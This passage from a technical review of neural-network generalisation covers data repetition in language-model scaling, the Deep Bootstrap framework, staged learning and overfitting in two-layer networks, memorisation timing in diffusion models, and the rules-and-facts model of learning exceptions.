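$U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $R$ is the number of passes after the first, and $R^*$ is about 15. However many passes a model makes, the formula's result stays below about 16 times $U$.

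The table applies the formula to models with 2.8 billion parameters that each processed 55 billion tokens. The last column is the average score on 19 language benchmarks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Passes | Distinct tokens (billions) | Value relative to all-new text (%) | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 100 | 20.9 |
| 4 | 14 | 93 | 20.6 |
| 7 | 9 | 85 | 19.7 |
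| 14 | 4 | 69 | 19.2 |
| 44 | 1.25 | 34 | 14.1 |

With 44 passes, validation loss began to rise partway through training. The formula cannot predict this rise, because it lets the value of repeated data fall to zero but not below. Training loss does not reveal the problem either, since it was lower for the models with more repetition. By this stage, the generalisation gap was no longer small.

The number of passes after which validation loss starts to rise is not fixed. When Muennighoff and colleagues had only 100 million distinct tokens, the best models made 20 to 60 passes and had 20 to 60 times the 7 million parameters that would be best for a single pass. They therefore had 1.4 to 4.2 parameters per distinct token, which made them overparameterised even relative to the number of distinct tokens. Their loss was less than half that of the single-pass model, but they took about 7,000 times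 as much computation. Even larger models and longer training increased the loss.

Model size and data repetition interact in the same way in diffusion language models, which generate text by refining a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports 24,000 training runs. Validation loss eventually rose for every model size and amount of data, and it rose later in smaller models trained on the same amount of data.

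A brief rise in validation loss does not always mean that overfitting has begun. The developers of Galactica, a scientific language model trained on 106 billion distinct tokens, stopped training when validation loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth pass. Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar spikes at the start of new passes in their largest models, but the loss soon began falling again. They suggest that Galactica would have improved with further training.

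### Reused data and endless fresh data

Image classifiers normally make many passes over their data, so single-pass training cannot directly explain why they generalise. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, asked how much a network would gain if every pass brought new images. They split the test error after $t$ steps into two parts:

$$\text{Test}(f_t)=\text{Test}(f_t^{\text{fresh}})+\big[\text{Test}(f_t)-\text{Test}(f_t^{\text{fresh}})\big]$$

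Here $f_t$ is a network trained on a fixed set, and $f_t^{\text{fresh}}$ is the same network trained for the same number of steps on examples it has never seen. The term in brackets is the bootstrap error, the extra error that comes from reusing data.

Measuring the bootstrap error for CIFAR-10 would take millions of real images, so "The Deep Bootstrap Framework" used 6 million similar images generated by a diffusion model, a network that produces images by removing noise step by step. A classifier that is 98.5% accurate labelled them. One copy of each network made 100 passes over 50,000 images, and the other made a single pass over 5 million. The paper compared the two copies when the first one's training error reached 1%, because after that the first hardly changes while the second keeps improving. It measured soft error, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the right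 answer.

Copies of a network trained on fresh images and on reused images had similar test soft errors, for architectures ranging from fully connected networks to modern convolutional ones. For 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, the two errors were often within 3 points of each other. The copies trained on fresh images had almost no generalisation gap by construction, while those trained on reused images often had a large one. A large gap therefore does not mean that reusing images made test performance much worse.

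This result changes what an explanation has to cover. For example, convolutional networks generalise better than fully connected ones, and in these experiments their faster learning from endless fresh images accounted for nearly all of the difference in test error. More training data and random cropping helped mainly by delaying the point at which the network fitted its training set, which gave it more time to improve.

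The framework does not explain why convolutional networks learn photographs quickly, or why reusing images raises test error so little. With random labels, both copies do no better than guessing on new images, so the bootstrap error is close to zero even though the generalisation gap is about 90 points.

The agreement was weaker with small training sets and without data augmentation, and it can fail in linear regression or when test error rises and falls during training. Test loss differed greatly between the two copies even where soft error agreed, because networks that fit their data exactly become overconfident. But Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments fit the same pattern, since the first few passes over the same text did little harm.

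### Learning early and memorising late

Arpit and colleagues had already seen networks learn general patterns before they fitted wrong labels. More recent theory predicts how long the interval between the two should be. Montanari and Urbani studied gradient flow on a two-layer network with $m$ hidden units:

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

The inputs are random vectors with $d$ coordinates. The label depends on the input's position along one hidden direction, plus noise. The number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights, and in the main example there are about three weights per example. If the output weights $a_i$ start at a moderate size, training has three stages:

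- **Learning:** Over a period that does not depend on $m$, the network finds the hidden direction. Training and test error fall together.
- **Plateau:** Training error falls slowly, test error stays roughly constant, and the gap remains small.
- **Overfitting:** After a time proportional to $m$, the network fits the noise. Training error falls to zero and test error rises.

The delay comes from the size of the output weights. By a theorem Bartlett proved in the 1990s, a network of this kind can fit pure noise only if its output weights average at least a constant times $\sqrt m$. In a network with 10,000 hidden units, output weights that start near 1 have to grow roughly a hundredfold, and gradient flow enlarges them slowly. As they grow, the network also loses the hidden direction it found earlier, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. It eventually predicts no better than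 a kernel method with fixed features. If the output weights start at a size proportional to $\sqrt m$, the network skips much of the useful learning and generalises badly.

In this theory, larger networks start to overfit later because their training data grows in proportion to their size. The larger diffusion language models overfitted sooner because the amount of text was fixed.

Most of these results come from a non-rigorous calculation, which replaces the network's errors with a Gaussian process that has the same mean and covariance and relies on methods from statistical physics and numerical solutions. Simulations of real two-layer networks matched it closely. Montanari and Urbani proved that the gap is at most a constant times $(a_0+a_1t)^2/\sqrt m$, where $t$ is the training time and $a_0$ and $a_1$ do not depend on $m$. This guarantees a small gap only for times well below $m^{1/4}$.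 Going from 100 hidden units to 10,000 makes the guaranteed period about 3 times longer, whereas the approximate theory predicts 100 times.

Diffusion models are a stricter test of generalisation, because a model that fit its training data perfectly would only copy the training images. These models learn the score, a function that points from a noisy image towards more probable images. The score that exactly minimises the training loss leads back to the training images.

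In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained diffusion models with 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as memorised if it was less than a third as far from its nearest training image as from its second nearest. The quality of the generated faces levelled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training image, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 images. By these figures, a model trained on fewer than about 330 images would start producing copies before it had learned to make good faces.

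Bonnaire and colleagues found that memorisation took longer with more images even when every image was used at every step. The delay therefore arises not only because, with a fixed batch size, each image in a larger training set is used less often. They attribute it to networks' tendency to learn smooth functions first, since the score that reproduces a large training set has a great deal of fine detail.

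They worked this out exactly for a model with fixed random features. Each component of its error shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of a matrix computed from the features. If two components have eigenvalues 1 and 0.001, less than 1% of the first component remains after time 5, but 99.5% of the second does. The large eigenvalues correspond to patterns shared by the whole population, and the small ones to details of the training set. Because of the small eigenvalues, the time the model takes to memorise grows in proportion to the number of training images.

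Wider networks learned and memorised sooner, so extra width did not close the window between learning and memorisation. Given enough training images, a network of fixed size cannot store them all and does not memorise them however long it trains. The experiments used SGD, low-resolution images and at most 16 million parameters. With Adam, which most developers use, networks trained on synthetic data went through the same two stages in far fewer steps. Commercial image generators can reproduce some of their training images, so the window does not prevent all memorisation.

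### Learning rules and exceptions together

Stopping early prevents a network from memorising noise, but it can also prevent it from learning useful exceptions. A language model has to learn the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and also remember that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, calculated when a model can do both. In their setup, a share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples, the "facts", have random labels, and a linear rule labels the rest. The facts are the same as label noise during training, but a successful model has to recall them as well as apply the rule to new inputs.

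A linear classifier cannot do both, because one that knew the rule perfectly would still get half of the facts wrong. Wide kernel methods have capacity to spare. For these methods, only two properties of the kernel matter: the strength $\mu_1$ of its linear part, which learns the rule, and the strength $\mu_\star$ of its nonlinear part, which can store facts. Under squared loss, the weight penalty that gives the best predictions on new inputs is

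$$\lambda=c\,\mu_1^2-\mu_\star^2,\qquad c=\frac{\pi}{2s^2}-1$$

Here $s=1-\varepsilon$ is the share of examples that follow the rule. If the formula gives a negative number, the best penalty is zero.

If 10% of the labels are facts, the best penalty falls to zero once $\mu_\star^2$ reaches $0.94\mu_1^2$. At that ratio, the method recalls every fact and applies the rule as well as any of these kernels can. Its error on new inputs is 20.8% with two rule examples per input coordinate, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. If half of the labels are facts, the ratio has to be 5.3, because the nonlinear part has more to store. A kernel with too little nonlinear capacity can predict just as well, but only with a penalty that prevents it from recalling some facts, while one with too much recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

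This is a form of benign overfitting, but memorising still makes learning less data-efficient. With many examples, these kernel methods need four times as much data to halve their error on new inputs, while the best possible method needs only twice as much. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network could match the best possible rate and still recall the facts.

Another version of the task used CIFAR-10 images, with cats and dogs as the rule and randomly labelled cars as the facts. With fixed kernels, better recall of the car labels still came with lower accuracy on new images. Deeper networks that learned their own features largely avoided this trade-off, but the theory does not yet explain how training produces those features.
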